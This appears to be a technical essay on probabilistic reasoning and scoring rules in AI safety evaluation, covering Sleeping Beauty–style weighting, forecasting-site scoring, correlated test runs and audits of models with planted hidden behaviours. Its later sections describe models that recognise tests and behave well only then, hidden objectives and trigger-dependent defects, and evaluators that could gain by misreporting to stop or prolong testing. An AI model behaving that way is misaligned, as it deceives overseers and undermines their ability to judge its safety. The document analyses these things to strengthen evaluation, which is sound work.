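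As the derivations for the scoring rules showed, averaging accuracy over the wakings within each outcome gives a credence of 1/2 in heads, and adding it up gives 1/3. Schwarz argues for averaging with the example of Fred, who will be teleported overnight. If a coin lands heads, the machine will send him to one moon. If it lands tails, it will send two copies of him, one to each of two moons. Fred forgets nothing. If he added up the accuracy of his copies, he would fall asleep with a credence of 1/2 in tails and plan to wake up with 2/3, without expecting any relevant evidence. Someone who reasoned this way would also become more and more confident, without evidence, in theories on which people constantly split, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

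Ackermans also attacks Lewis's original argument. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, however the coin lands. She learns nothing about the coin from the dream, so by Lewis's principle her credence in heads is still 1/2. But she does not know which day it is, so part of that 1/2 is her credence that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that possibility, and her credence in heads must fall below 1/2. If she considered the four combinations of coin and day equally likely during the dream, it falls to 1/3.

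A halfer can answer that the original Beauty has no dreams. Ackermans replies that remembering a dream gives Beauty no evidence about the coin, so anyone who thinks evidence alone determines credence must treat the two cases alike. Schwarz rejects that premise, and the argument also does not apply to his version of the story, in which the researchers erase Beauty's memory only after tails. If she were dreaming on Tuesday after heads, she would remember Monday.

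Ackermans's repaired averaging rule, which averages only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart, gives 1/2 without dreams and 1/3 with them. A halfer who cares only about expected accuracy could accept this difference, but should arguably also care about the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs after she learns that it is Monday. If those beliefs count equally, the best credence in heads under the Brier loss is about 0.42, and other accuracy measures give other values. The accuracy defence of 1/2 therefore depends on which later beliefs one counts, and it is hard to see what would justify that choice, though Ackermans has not shown that every defence of 1/2 must fail.

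### When an evaluation has the structure of the puzzle

This problem arises in an AI evaluation only if the evaluator is isolated and the episode count is informative. A human auditor with a log of all the runs is not isolated and can treat the number of sessions as evidence, but an AI grader that reads each transcript in a fresh context may be isolated. Barlow suggests that using AI observers could remove some quibbles about the original story, since experimenters can control exactly what an AI observes and erase its memory completely.

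In practice, a run number, a date or a remark about an earlier failure can easily reveal whether a transcript comes from a first session or a follow-up. With the infallible monitor of the running example, learning that a session is a follow-up proves that the system has the defect, while learning that it is the first lowers the thirder's probability of a defect to 0.10. A randomly chosen task, like the colour of Beauty's pyjamas, does not resolve the puzzle.

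The count is no longer informative if the developer fixes ten runs for every system in advance, or grades only one randomly drawn transcript from each system. In both cases the probability is 0.10, if the transcripts themselves carry no evidence. If the developer instead draws transcripts from the combined pool of all systems, the episode weighting applies again and the probability is 0.53.

How the software starts the grader can matter too. Suppose it reserves ten slots for every system and starts a fresh grader in each, even when the slot is empty. Before the grader opens its slot, the probability of a defect is 0.10. A defective system fills all ten slots and a sound one fills one, so finding a transcript is ordinary evidence, and the probability rises to

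0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53

This corresponds to Beauty's dream. Schwarz's averaging gives the same answer here if it includes the reports on empty slots, just as he accepts 1/3 for a version where Beauty wakes on both days whatever the coin shows. The dispute remains if the software starts a grader only when a transcript exists.

Even then, the case for 1/2 may be weaker for a grader than for Beauty. Lewis and Schwarz both start from what Beauty believed on Sunday, but a fresh copy of a grader remembers no earlier belief. A defender of 1/2 would have to treat the model's weights and a base rate in its instructions as the earlier belief that each copy inherits. Fred's case suggests Schwarz could accept this.

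### How the decision picks the weighting

The developer can choose well without deciding which probability is right. Armstrong's method compares policies from the outside, using only the quantities that everyone accepts, here the prior π and the episode counts.

Suppose a human review of one session costs £30 and prevents £100 of damage if the system has the defect. A review is worthwhile if the probability of a defect exceeds 0.30. Reviewing all 190 sessions from a hundred systems costs £5,700 and prevents £10,000 of damage, so the developer should review them. The developer would reach this decision by using the episode-weighted probability of 0.53 rather than the state-weighted 0.10, which is below the threshold.

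Now suppose the developer is deciding whether to withhold a system from release. Withholding it would cost £30 in lost business, and releasing a defective system would cause £100 of damage in total. The threshold is again 0.30. Withholding all hundred systems would cost £3,000 and prevent £1,000 of damage, so the developer should release them. The state-weighted probability of 0.10 gives the right answer here, however many sessions each system had.

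The developer could also plan the session reviews with 0.10, provided it counts ten sessions' worth of costs and benefits for a defective system. The evidential thirder makes the mistake of using 0.53 and also multiplying by ten. The developer would then approve reviews costing up to about £92 each. At £80 each, it would spend £15,200 to prevent £10,000 of damage.

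## Scoring an evaluator who remembers earlier episodes

An evaluator that remembers earlier sessions knows which session it is reading, so the dispute between halfers and thirders does not arise. In the running example, every system gets a first session, where the evaluator's probability of a defect is 0.10. At any follow-up, that probability is 1.

As before, whether the evaluator does best by reporting these beliefs depends on how the developer combines the losses, but memory reverses which method distorts reports. Per-state averaging, which led an isolated evaluator to report π, now distorts the first report, while summed scoring no longer causes distortion.

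### The best report at each episode

Let p_t be the probability of a defect given everything the evaluator knows at episode t, including the fact that episode t took place, and let q_t be its report. Assume for now that the reports have no effect on how long testing goes on. If episode t takes place, its expected loss is

p_t L(q_t, 1) + (1 − p_t) L(q_t, 0)

Since L is strictly proper, only q_t = p_t minimises this. If the episode does not take place, there is no report and no loss. Summed scoring adds these terms, and each report appears in only one, so the evaluator does best by reporting its true belief every time.

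An isolated evaluator cannot treat the terms separately, because it has to give the same report in all the episodes that it cannot tell apart. A remembering evaluator can. In the running example, its expected total loss is

0.1 L(q_1, 1) + 0.9 L(q_1, 0) + 0.1 [L(q_2, 1) + … + L(q_10, 1)]

The first two terms are lowest at q_1 = 0.10, and the terms in brackets are lowest when all the later reports are 1.

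The evaluator has to treat the fact that an episode occurred as evidence about whether the system is defective. The fallible monitor from the earlier example finds anomalies in 80 percent of defective systems and 20 percent of sound ones. Defective systems that get a second session make up 8 percent of all systems, and sound systems that get one make up 18 percent. The probability of a defect at the start of a second session is therefore 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, before the evaluator reads any of the transcript.

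### Dividing by the number of episodes

Per-state averaging divides each loss by the number of episodes that the system turns out to have, which the evaluator does not yet know at the first session. The part of the expected loss that depends on the first report is

0.1 × (1/10) L(q_1, 1) + 0.9 L(q_1, 0) = 0.01 L(q_1, 1) + 0.9 L(q_1, 0)

The best first report is therefore 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. The first report makes up the whole average for a sound system but only a tenth of it for a defective one, so missing a defect adds little to the loss. Under the Brier loss, an evaluator that honestly reports 0.10 has an expected loss of 0.0171 per system, over 70 percent more than the 0.0099 it would get by reporting 0.011. A grading model trained on such averages would learn to be almost certain that every new system is sound.

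In general, dividing by the realised number of episodes, N, multiplies the odds in the evaluator's best report by a factor. This factor is the expected value of 1/N if the system is defective, divided by its expected value if the system is sound, both given what the evaluator knows so far. In the running example, the factor is 1/10, the inverse of the factor of ten that summed scoring applied to an isolated evaluator. With the fallible monitor, the factor at the first session is 0.28/0.82, and the best report is 0.037. At a second session, the evaluator knows there will be ten sessions, so the factor is 1 and the honest report, 0.31, is best.

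The developer can divide every system's total by a number fixed in advance, such as ten, even if some systems had only one session. All losses shrink by the same factor, so the best reports stay the same. This amounts to giving each session that never took place a loss of zero. The developer can also give some sessions more weight than others, provided it sets the weights before testing and applies them whatever the state. But if a system that is sound had only one session, and the developer repeats the loss from that session for the nine that never took place, the best first report is 0.011 again.

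Pooled averaging lies in between. If the evaluator knows nothing about the other systems in the batch, its best first report is 0.021 for a batch of two and 0.096 for a batch of a hundred.

| Rule | Isolated evaluator | Remembering evaluator, first session |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scoring | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Total divided by a fixed ten | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Pooled averaging, 100 systems | 0.51 | 0.096 |
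| Per-state averaging | 0.10 | 0.011 |

In *Forward-looking scoring rules*, Pruss (2026) proved a related result about an agent that lives for a fixed number of moments and learns something new at each. The agent's lifetime score is the sum of its accuracy scores at those moments. If the score for a single moment is strictly proper, so is the lifetime score, so the agent cannot expect to gain by swapping its present beliefs for others and updating those instead. Pruss warned that the lifetime score might stop being proper when lifespans are random, as real ones are, and that this question needs further work.

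The derivation above suggests a partial answer. The total should remain proper if the agent always knows that it is still alive and its beliefs do not affect when it dies, because each moment then adds a term that it can optimise separately. An average over the lifetime can fail because the agent doesn't know the divisor until the end, and the divisor may depend on what the agent is uncertain about.

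### Forecasting sites and questions that end early

Forecasting sites faced this problem before AI evaluators did. A forecaster can update a forecast on one question for months, and all those forecasts share a single outcome. A question about whether an event will happen before a deadline may close on the day the event happens, so the number of days it stays open depends on the outcome.

GJ Open is a public forecasting site that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, a research project on crowd forecasting. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, GJ Open computes a Brier score for each day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, then averages these scores. For its leaderboards, it subtracts the crowd's median score from the forecaster's and multiplies the difference by the share of possible days on which the forecaster was active. Questions about whether an event will happen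 before a deadline generally close as soon as it happens. For someone who forecasts from the first day, the average of the daily scores is per-state averaging, with days as episodes.

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a score of this kind is not proper. In its example, an event has a 10 percent chance of happening at the two-week mark, and otherwise the question closes after a year with the answer no. The forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. The expected loss is

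0.1 (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) q²

and the best early report is 74 percent. The odds formula gives the same figure, because the honest odds of 1/9 are multiplied by 52/2, the ratio of the two lengths. The report moves up here and down in the running example because the event shortens the question, whereas a defect lengthens the testing.

The distortion can be even larger for a two-year question with a 1 percent chance of ending on its first day. The paper gives a best report of 99.86 percent, but this appears to be a slip, since its own formula gives about 88 percent. As a possible real case, it cites a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand, where the consensus started excessively high. The paper does not suggest that forecasters did this deliberately, and one question cannot show that the scoring rule was the cause.

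Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the equivalent of a fixed divisor. Its *New scoring system* (2016) introduced time-averaged scores, partly to address a concern about early resolutions. Under the current rule, described in its *Scores FAQ*, the score is averaged from a question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as a score of zero. The site calls this *score truncation* and justifies it by the principle derived above, that the weight of each day must not depend on the outcome.

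In a worked example from Metaculus, Alex has a 20 percent chance of failing a performance review this week and being fired on the spot. If Alex passes, there is still a 5 percent chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24 percent this week and 5 percent afterwards. On Metaculus's scale, where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores zero, the expected scores are:

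| First-week forecast | Without truncation | With truncation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 percent (honest) | +36 | +56 |
| 99 percent | +68 | +48 |

Truncation lowers the best first-week forecast from about 93 percent to 24 percent, the forecaster's honest estimate. But truncation also gives a small score to a forecaster who correctly predicts an early event. Someone who gave 99 percent in the first week would score about +2 if Alex were fired that week, instead of +99.

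Even fixed weights do not help if forecasters care more about points they will receive soon. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes a highly ranked forecaster on a question that could resolve positively at any time but negatively only years later. He wrote that he probably wouldn't care about his predictions on the site by then. Caring less about later points has the same effect as giving a negative outcome less weight.

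Prizes for the top places also give forecasters an incentive to distort their forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players. A perfect predictor finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when it forecast honestly, and could raise this to 17.3 percent by distorting two of its forecasts. The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker in tournaments with more than about ten questions. A developer that keeps only the best-scoring of several grading models is running a similar tournament, and ten sessions of one system count as fewer than ten questions because they all share one outcome. Metaculus usually changes a question's weight in a tournament if the question is highly correlated with others.

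### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the same idea to an AI agent that reports, at each step of a task, the probability that it will eventually succeed. The shared fact is the final outcome of the run, and the steps take the place of episodes. Their *Trajectory Proper Score*, written here as a loss with S = 1 for success, is

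w_1 L(q_1, S) + w_2 L(q_2, S) + … + w_T L(q_T, S)

where T is the number of steps and the weights w_t are positive. They prove that if L is strictly proper and the evaluator fixes the weights beforehand, the unique best report at every step is the true probability of success given the history so far. The steps can depend on one another in any way, because the proof applies strict propriety separately at each step, as in the derivation above.

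Common measures of an agent's confidence do not have this property. AUROC, for example, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Like other ranking measures, it depends only on order, so an agent that halved all its probabilities would get the same AUROC.

Calibration error compares average confidence with the success rate within bins of similar confidence, so even a constant forecast can have zero calibration error. Suppose half of all tasks have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Forecasting each task's true probability and forecasting 0.5 for every task both give a calibration error of zero, but their Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.25, respectively.

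Another common practice is to average a run's reports and score only the average. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at the first step, then moves to 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. Honest reports average 0.6 or 0.4, but the best single number is the latest probability, 0.7 or 0.3. The agent can therefore score better by exaggerating its second report to 0.9 or 0.1, which brings the average to 0.7 or 0.3.

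Raghu and colleagues tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, on four benchmarks to see how much the choice of measure matters. On 201 completed runs of Tau2-Bench, the model's stated confidence was mostly 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, but it succeeded only 44 percent of the time. A standard recalibration mapped these three values to 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the average log loss fell from 6.35 to 0.68. A constant forecast at the overall success rate had a log loss of 0.69, so the recalibrated confidence added little information about individual runs.

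The theorem does not fully match these experiments. The standard weights decline steadily over a run, and the experiments scale them to add up to one over each run's realised length. According to an appendix, the theorem applies separately to runs of each length, but an agent at its first step does not know how long its run will be. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 9 steps and the other half fail after 29. The first step then has a weight of 0.2 in a successful run and 0.067 in a failed one, so the best first report is 0.75, although the probability of success is 0.5.

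These lengths are realistic. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, completed runs averaged 9.9 steps, while many others reached the limit of 30. This problem probably explains little of the Tau2-Bench result, since the log loss heavily penalizes near-certainty about runs that mostly fail under any reasonable weights.

Runs that reach a step limit have no known outcome. Ideally, the evaluator would weight the losses for success and failure by the probability that the run would have succeeded if continued. A simpler score counts all such runs as failures, which rewards reporting the probability of succeeding within the limit instead. To measure the effect, the researchers resumed stopped runs of HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, up to ten times each. Of the 87 usable runs, about two thirds never succeeded, but 23 percent succeeded more than half the time. Using these success rates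 in the score raised the average log loss from 0.47 to 0.57.

### When the report decides whether testing continues

The results so far assume that the evaluator's reports do not affect how long testing lasts, but a developer may well use them to decide whether to continue. Suppose the developer drops the monitor and orders another session whenever the evaluator reports at least 0.05, up to ten sessions in total. Suppose also that the transcripts again carry no evidence.

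An honest evaluator reports 0.10 every time, with an expected Brier loss of 0.09 per session and 0.90 over ten sessions. If it reports 0.04 at the first session, testing ends and its total expected loss is 0.0936. The false report adds 0.0036, the square of the difference between 0.04 and 0.10, to the first session's expected loss but avoids the losses from the other nine sessions.

Summed losses can reward false alarms in the same way. If the developer stops testing and withdraws the system as soon as the evaluator reports 0.90, reporting 0.90 at the first session has an expected loss of 0.73. That is still lower than the expected loss of 0.90 from ten honest reports, even though the evaluator thinks the system is probably sound.

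Informative transcripts weaken these incentives. If the second transcript would settle the question, honest reporting has an expected total loss of 0.09, and neither false report lowers it. With less informative transcripts, reporting 0.04 lowers the expected total loss whenever the expected losses from later sessions exceed 0.0036.

Subtracting a constant from every loss changes nothing when the number of episodes is fixed, but it can reverse the incentive when reports affect how long testing continues. If the developer subtracts 0.25, so that a report of 0.5 scores zero, an honest report of 0.10 has an expected loss of −0.16, and each extra session lowers the expected total. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.02 would gain by reporting 0.05 to keep the testing going. Metaculus's scale also gives 50 percent a score of zero, but this matters only for a forecaster who can influence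 when a question resolves.

The theorem for the Trajectory Proper Score does not cover this case, because it takes the probabilities of the different possible runs as given. Raghu and colleagues also acknowledge that stopping a run because it seems likely to fail violates the assumptions behind their treatment of unfinished runs. Yet they recommend good probabilities partly because people use them to decide when to hand a task to a human, and a report used that way changes the run.

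One possible fix is to count the last report again for every planned session that did not take place. In the first example, reporting 0.04 would then have a total expected loss of 0.936, which is worse than reporting honestly. But an evaluator whose honest report is just below the threshold might exaggerate to see another informative transcript. And if the state also affects when testing stops, this fix brings back the distortion that produced 0.011.

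A safer design separates the score from the decision to continue. The developer can let an unscored evaluator make that decision, or score only the report from the first session, since every system gets a first session. Later events can't change the loss on that first report, so reporting the honest 0.10 is best under any stopping rule, but the developer then has no score for the later reports.

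## How far repeated runs can move belief about a shared state

A good scoring rule rewards an evaluator for reporting what it believes, but the evaluator still has to work out what to believe after reading ten transcripts. Bayes' rule gives the answer, most simply in odds:

posterior odds of a defect = prior odds × P(runs | S = 1) / P(runs | S = 0)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of seeing these runs if the system has the defect divided by the probability of seeing them if it is sound.

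Multiplying the likelihood ratios from several runs is valid only if the runs are independent given the state, meaning that someone who already knew the state would learn nothing about one run from another. Suppose each of ten transcripts is three times as likely to come from a defective system as from a sound one. If they are independent given the state, the combined ratio is 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and the probability of a defect rises from 0.10 to 0.9998. If the last nine are copies of the first, the combined ratio is 3, and the probability rises only to 0.25.

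Conditioning each run on the earlier ones always works. The second run's likelihood ratio is then P(run 2 | run 1, S = 1) / P(run 2 | run 1, S = 0). If the second run is a copy of the first, this ratio is 1.

An evaluator who knows only how often single runs fail cannot calculate these conditional ratios. *agent-risk* (2026) proves bounds on what can be inferred from such separate records. If each of two runs is clean with probability 0.7 given the defect, the probability that both are clean is between 0.4 and 0.7, or 0.49 if the runs are independent. For ten runs, the range is 0 to 0.7. Therefore, if a sound system never fails, one clean run lowers the probability of a defect from 0.10 to 0.072, and ten clean runs may lower it no further. To narrow the range, the evaluator needs records that link several runs of the same system. *R-BED* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind for pairs of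 safety controls unless someone has shown that the controls fail independently.

### A defect that needs a trigger

Suppose a defect causes failures only if the test environment contains a trigger, such as a particular kind of file. The environment contains the trigger with probability 0.5. If it does, a defective system fails in 60 percent of runs. A sound system never fails.

A defective system fails in 30 percent of runs on average, so an evaluator might treat ten clean runs as ten independent events of probability 0.7. But all ten runs share the environment, so their joint probability given the defect is

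0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.50005

The probability that a defective system produces only clean runs never drops below 0.5, however many runs follow, because there is an even chance that the defect could not have shown in any of them. Clean runs can therefore at most halve the odds of a defect, from 1/9 to 1/18.

| Clean runs | Probability of a defect, one shared environment | Same, if the runs were independent |
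|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.061 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.053 | practically 0 |

The first passing run shifts belief as much as the independent calculation implies, and nearly all the difference from that calculation comes from later passes. A single failure would show that the system is unsound, since sound systems never fail here.

The same ten runs provide much more evidence if the evaluator spreads them over environments that each have their own even chance of containing the trigger. If all ten runs are clean, the probability of a defect falls to 0.028 with five runs in each of two environments, 0.007 with two in each of five, and 0.003 with one in each of ten, which is the same as for ten independent runs.

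A shared assumption can limit what repeated runs show, just as a shared environment can. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten research papers, all written by AI agents, that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rest on the same theory of how such agents behave, treating them as independent makes the safety assessment overconfident, even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Suppose each paper's finding is three times as likely if the agent is not scheming, but there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers would have been just as reassuring about a schemer. Ten papers then reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of about ten, not 59,049, and a hundred papers would reduce them barely any further.

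Bowkis and colleagues add that such dependence can be hard to detect. A group of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated, and a new capability in the next agent can undermine many papers at once.

### When the failure rate itself varies

A trigger that is either present or absent is the simplest case. More generally, the failure rate could take any value between 0 and 1, varying from one system or test set-up to another and staying fixed across the runs that share one. The usual model draws the rate from a beta distribution, which makes the number of failures *beta-binomial*. Let μ be the mean failure rate and ρ the intraclass correlation, and set a = μ(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1). The probability of no failures in n runs that share one rate is

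b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each factor is the probability that the next run is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. With a mean rate of 1 percent and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91. The first factor is 0.99 and the hundredth is 0.9992, because each clean run makes a low rate more likely. The product of all hundred factors, which is the probability that every run is clean, is about 0.79. For a hundred independent runs at 1 percent, that probability would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

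If this describes defective systems and sound ones never fail, a hundred clean runs lower the probability that a system is defective from 0.10 to 0.081. An evaluator who assumed the runs were independent would lower it to 0.039.

The correlation matters so much because the rates vary widely around their mean of 1 percent. With these values, about two thirds of the rates are below one in a thousand, and a few are high enough to raise the mean. A clean record mostly indicates that the set-up is one of the many with a low rate. If the hundred runs are instead split into ten groups of ten, each with its own rate, the probability that all are clean falls to about 0.50.

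Dividing the number of runs by the design effect is a poor substitute here. It reduces the hundred runs to 9.2 effective ones, and 0.99 to the power 9.2 is 0.91, well above 0.79. Kaur warns that putting an effective number into a binomial formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends the beta-binomial model.

Correlation between runs also makes the usual tables for failure-free tests unreliable. *R-BED* gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of trials without a failure needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. It notes that these numbers assume independent trials drawn from the conditions of actual use. In the beta-binomial example, where all runs share a single failure rate with a mean of 1 percent, the probability of 299 runs without a failure is 0.72, compared with 0.05 for independent runs.

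### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how much a test could show at best. A procedure's *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk, within a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. For a fixed set of prompts, a result with no harmful outputs reaches the ceiling for safety.

Let u be the rate of harmful outputs if the risk is elevated, and suppose an acceptable model produces them half as often. The likelihood ratio for n clean independent trials is

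[(1 − u) / (1 − u/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, gives a ratio of about 0.07 when u is 1 percent, so a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 14. When u is 0.1 percent, the ratio is 0.77, which barely changes them. Kaur calculates how many clean trials each reduction in the odds needs:

| Harm rate if risk is elevated | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
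|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

With a budget of 100,000 trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For categories with rates this low, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

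The reduction a developer needs in the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the prior and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall to 1 to 100. From even odds, that is a reduction by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 percent. From the running example's odds of 1 to 9, the factor is about 11, which takes 478 trials.

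Kaur also claims that above a certain harm rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is odd at the rate Kaur uses to illustrate it. With 520 prompts and u at 1 percent, an elevated-risk model should produce about five harmful outputs and an acceptable model between two and three. A single harmful output is then also evidence of safety, though weaker evidence than a clean result. At low enough rates, a single harmful output is evidence of danger, and below about 0.13 percent it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

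The theorems assume approximately independent trials, and the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. If the prompts come in families of 25, each built from one template, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts give about the same precision as 153 independent ones. Even a large, independent sample bounds the harm rate only on prompts like those in the test. Kaur acknowledges all these limits and also leaves open how to combine the ceilings of different kinds of evidence.

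### What counts as one trial

The same formula covers human and automated attackers if the two harm rates are replaced with the attack's probabilities of success against an elevated-risk model and an acceptable one. A skilled attack can then provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. If a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against an elevated-risk model and 10 percent against an acceptable one, its failure cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. According to Kaur, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match this at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But if the campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against both, its failure provides no evidence, so a high success rate alone does not make an attack informative.

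Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts and chooses each based on the last reply. The campaign succeeds or fails as a whole. The 90 and 10 percent describe that whole attempt, so applying them to each prompt would count the same evidence a hundred times. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. The individual prompts still carry evidence, but weighing them separately would require the probability of each reply given everything before it, which is usually unknown.

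Five independent campaigns that all fail would cut the odds by a factor of 9⁵, which is again 59,049. But if all five use a method whose blind spot causes every miss, and they share their false alarms too, together they would cut the odds only by a factor of nine.

Engineers call this *common-cause failure*, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies their standard model of it to AI auditors. If two auditors each miss a problem 10 percent of the time, both miss it 1 percent of the time when their misses are independent and 10 percent of the time when their misses are perfectly correlated. If auditors built on the same model share more than one percentage point of those misses, adding one auditor built on a different model helps more than adding any number built on the same one. The calculation assumes that auditors with nothing in common miss independently,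 which is optimistic because some problems are hard for everyone.

Agreement among many runs is especially misleading when their errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together about 5 times in 100 million. If the hidden variables that decide whether each is right have a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about 5 times in 10,000, and at 0.5 to about 150 times in 10,000. Suppose the advisers judge whether a system has a defect and are equally accurate whether or not it does. A unanimous verdict would have a likelihood ratio of about 140,000 if they were independent. All 14 cannot be right more often than any one of them is, so the ratio is at most about 1,400 at a correlation of 0.2 and 47 at 0.5. The panels are synthetic,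 so the correlations are illustrations, not measurements of real AI models.

### A single policy adopted under test

A capable model may notice that someone is testing it and behave well for that reason. Kaur argues that if the model then follows a single policy throughout the evaluation, the test results depend on its safety only through that policy. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, then implies that all the results together cannot carry more information about the model's safety than the policy does.

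The limit for a single set of results follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of the results is an average over the policies the model might have adopted, so their likelihood ratio cannot be more extreme than that of the most revealing policy. Suppose a defective system has an 80 percent chance of recognising the evaluation, and if it does, it behaves exactly like a sound one in every run. However many clean runs there are, their likelihood ratio never falls below 0.8, and the probability of a defect stays above 0.08. This is a case of the trigger example, where the trigger is the system's belief that nobody is testing it.

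The argument assumes that the model recognises the test either in every run or in none. If it instead has an independent 80 percent chance of recognising the test in each run, and fails 60 percent of the runs in which it does not, each run has a 0.88 probability of being clean. A hundred clean runs would then lower the probability of a defect to about 3 in 10 million. The limit also does not matter if sound and defective systems behave differently under test, because their behaviour then reveals the state. It does not necessarily apply to evidence other than behaviour, such as measurements of a model's internal activations. Kaur presents the limit as a likely consequence of strategic behaviour, not as a proof that adaptive testing cannot do better.

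To estimate how often a procedure catches dangerous models, Kaur recommends trying it on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. But the estimate will be too high if the real target can tell it is being tested and the reference model cannot.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can make such reference models by training a hidden behaviour into a language model, and then ask auditors to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that three of four teams auditing the same model found its hidden goal. The three successes are evidence that this goal was discoverable, but the experiment included only one goal.

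Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with AI agents that could repeat the same investigation from the same starting point. A single agent found the goal 13 percent of the time, often because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When an outer agent collected the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Four independent attempts at 13 percent each would succeed at least once 43 percent of the time. If the outer agent drew on many more than four investigations, either they overlapped or it sometimes failed to recognise the right answer.

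Anthropic developed and tested this agent on the same model, so the result may not carry over to other models. A second Anthropic agent, which builds behavioural tests, distinguished models with a given behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of its runs. Its failures were concentrated in a few subtle behaviours, so they were not independent. A third agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent for its detection rate, even if the ten are a random sample of the behaviours that matter.

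In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using four recipes for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. An investigator agent questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and a grading model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools. The average success rate was 35.5 percent with ordinary chat alone and 58 percent with the best tool, which has another model write varied text for the target to continue.

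Averaging estimates how often a new investigation of these models would succeed. It does not pool the 16 investigations into one verdict, and it can hide a lot of variation. With chat alone, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but it found one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. Suppose a new model has a hidden behaviour that is equally likely to be as easy to find as the first or as hard to find as the second. The average success rate is 50 percent, so ten failures in a row would have a probability of 0.001 if they were independent. The actual probability is 0.26, because ten failures are quite likely if the behaviour is hard to find.

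In one of the behaviours, which closely resembles the trigger example, the model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it and treats everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that ordinary prompting often fails to elicit such behaviours, and the agent cannot identify something it never observes. More conversations of the same kind would not help much. A tool that made the model write the user's messages did help, because the model invented users from Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

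Different tools also miss different things. Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool, raised the agent's successes on a model's habit of deferring to users from 17 to 41 of 64, but lowered them on animal welfare from 60 to 37. An auditor with time for two investigations would often learn more by using a different tool for the second than by repeating the first.

The number of models in the benchmark limits what it can show about new ones. Each set of tools has 896 investigations behind it. If these were all independent, the 35.5 percent would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If every investigation of a given model gave the same result, there would effectively be only 56 trials, and the standard error would be 6.4 points. If all models with the same behaviour also gave the same result, there would effectively be 14 trials, and the standard error would be 12.8 points.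 The actual standard error is somewhere between 1.6 and 12.8 points. Comparisons between tools can be more precise because all the tools are tested on the same models.

The models also share their training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their first models sometimes wrote the user's next message as well as their own. They traced this to a data error in one of the two methods for teaching models not to confess, a method shared by half of the 56 models. They then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Even without errors, average success varied with the training recipe, from 51 percent for the easiest to 22 percent for the hardest. On the hardest, no tool outperformed ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

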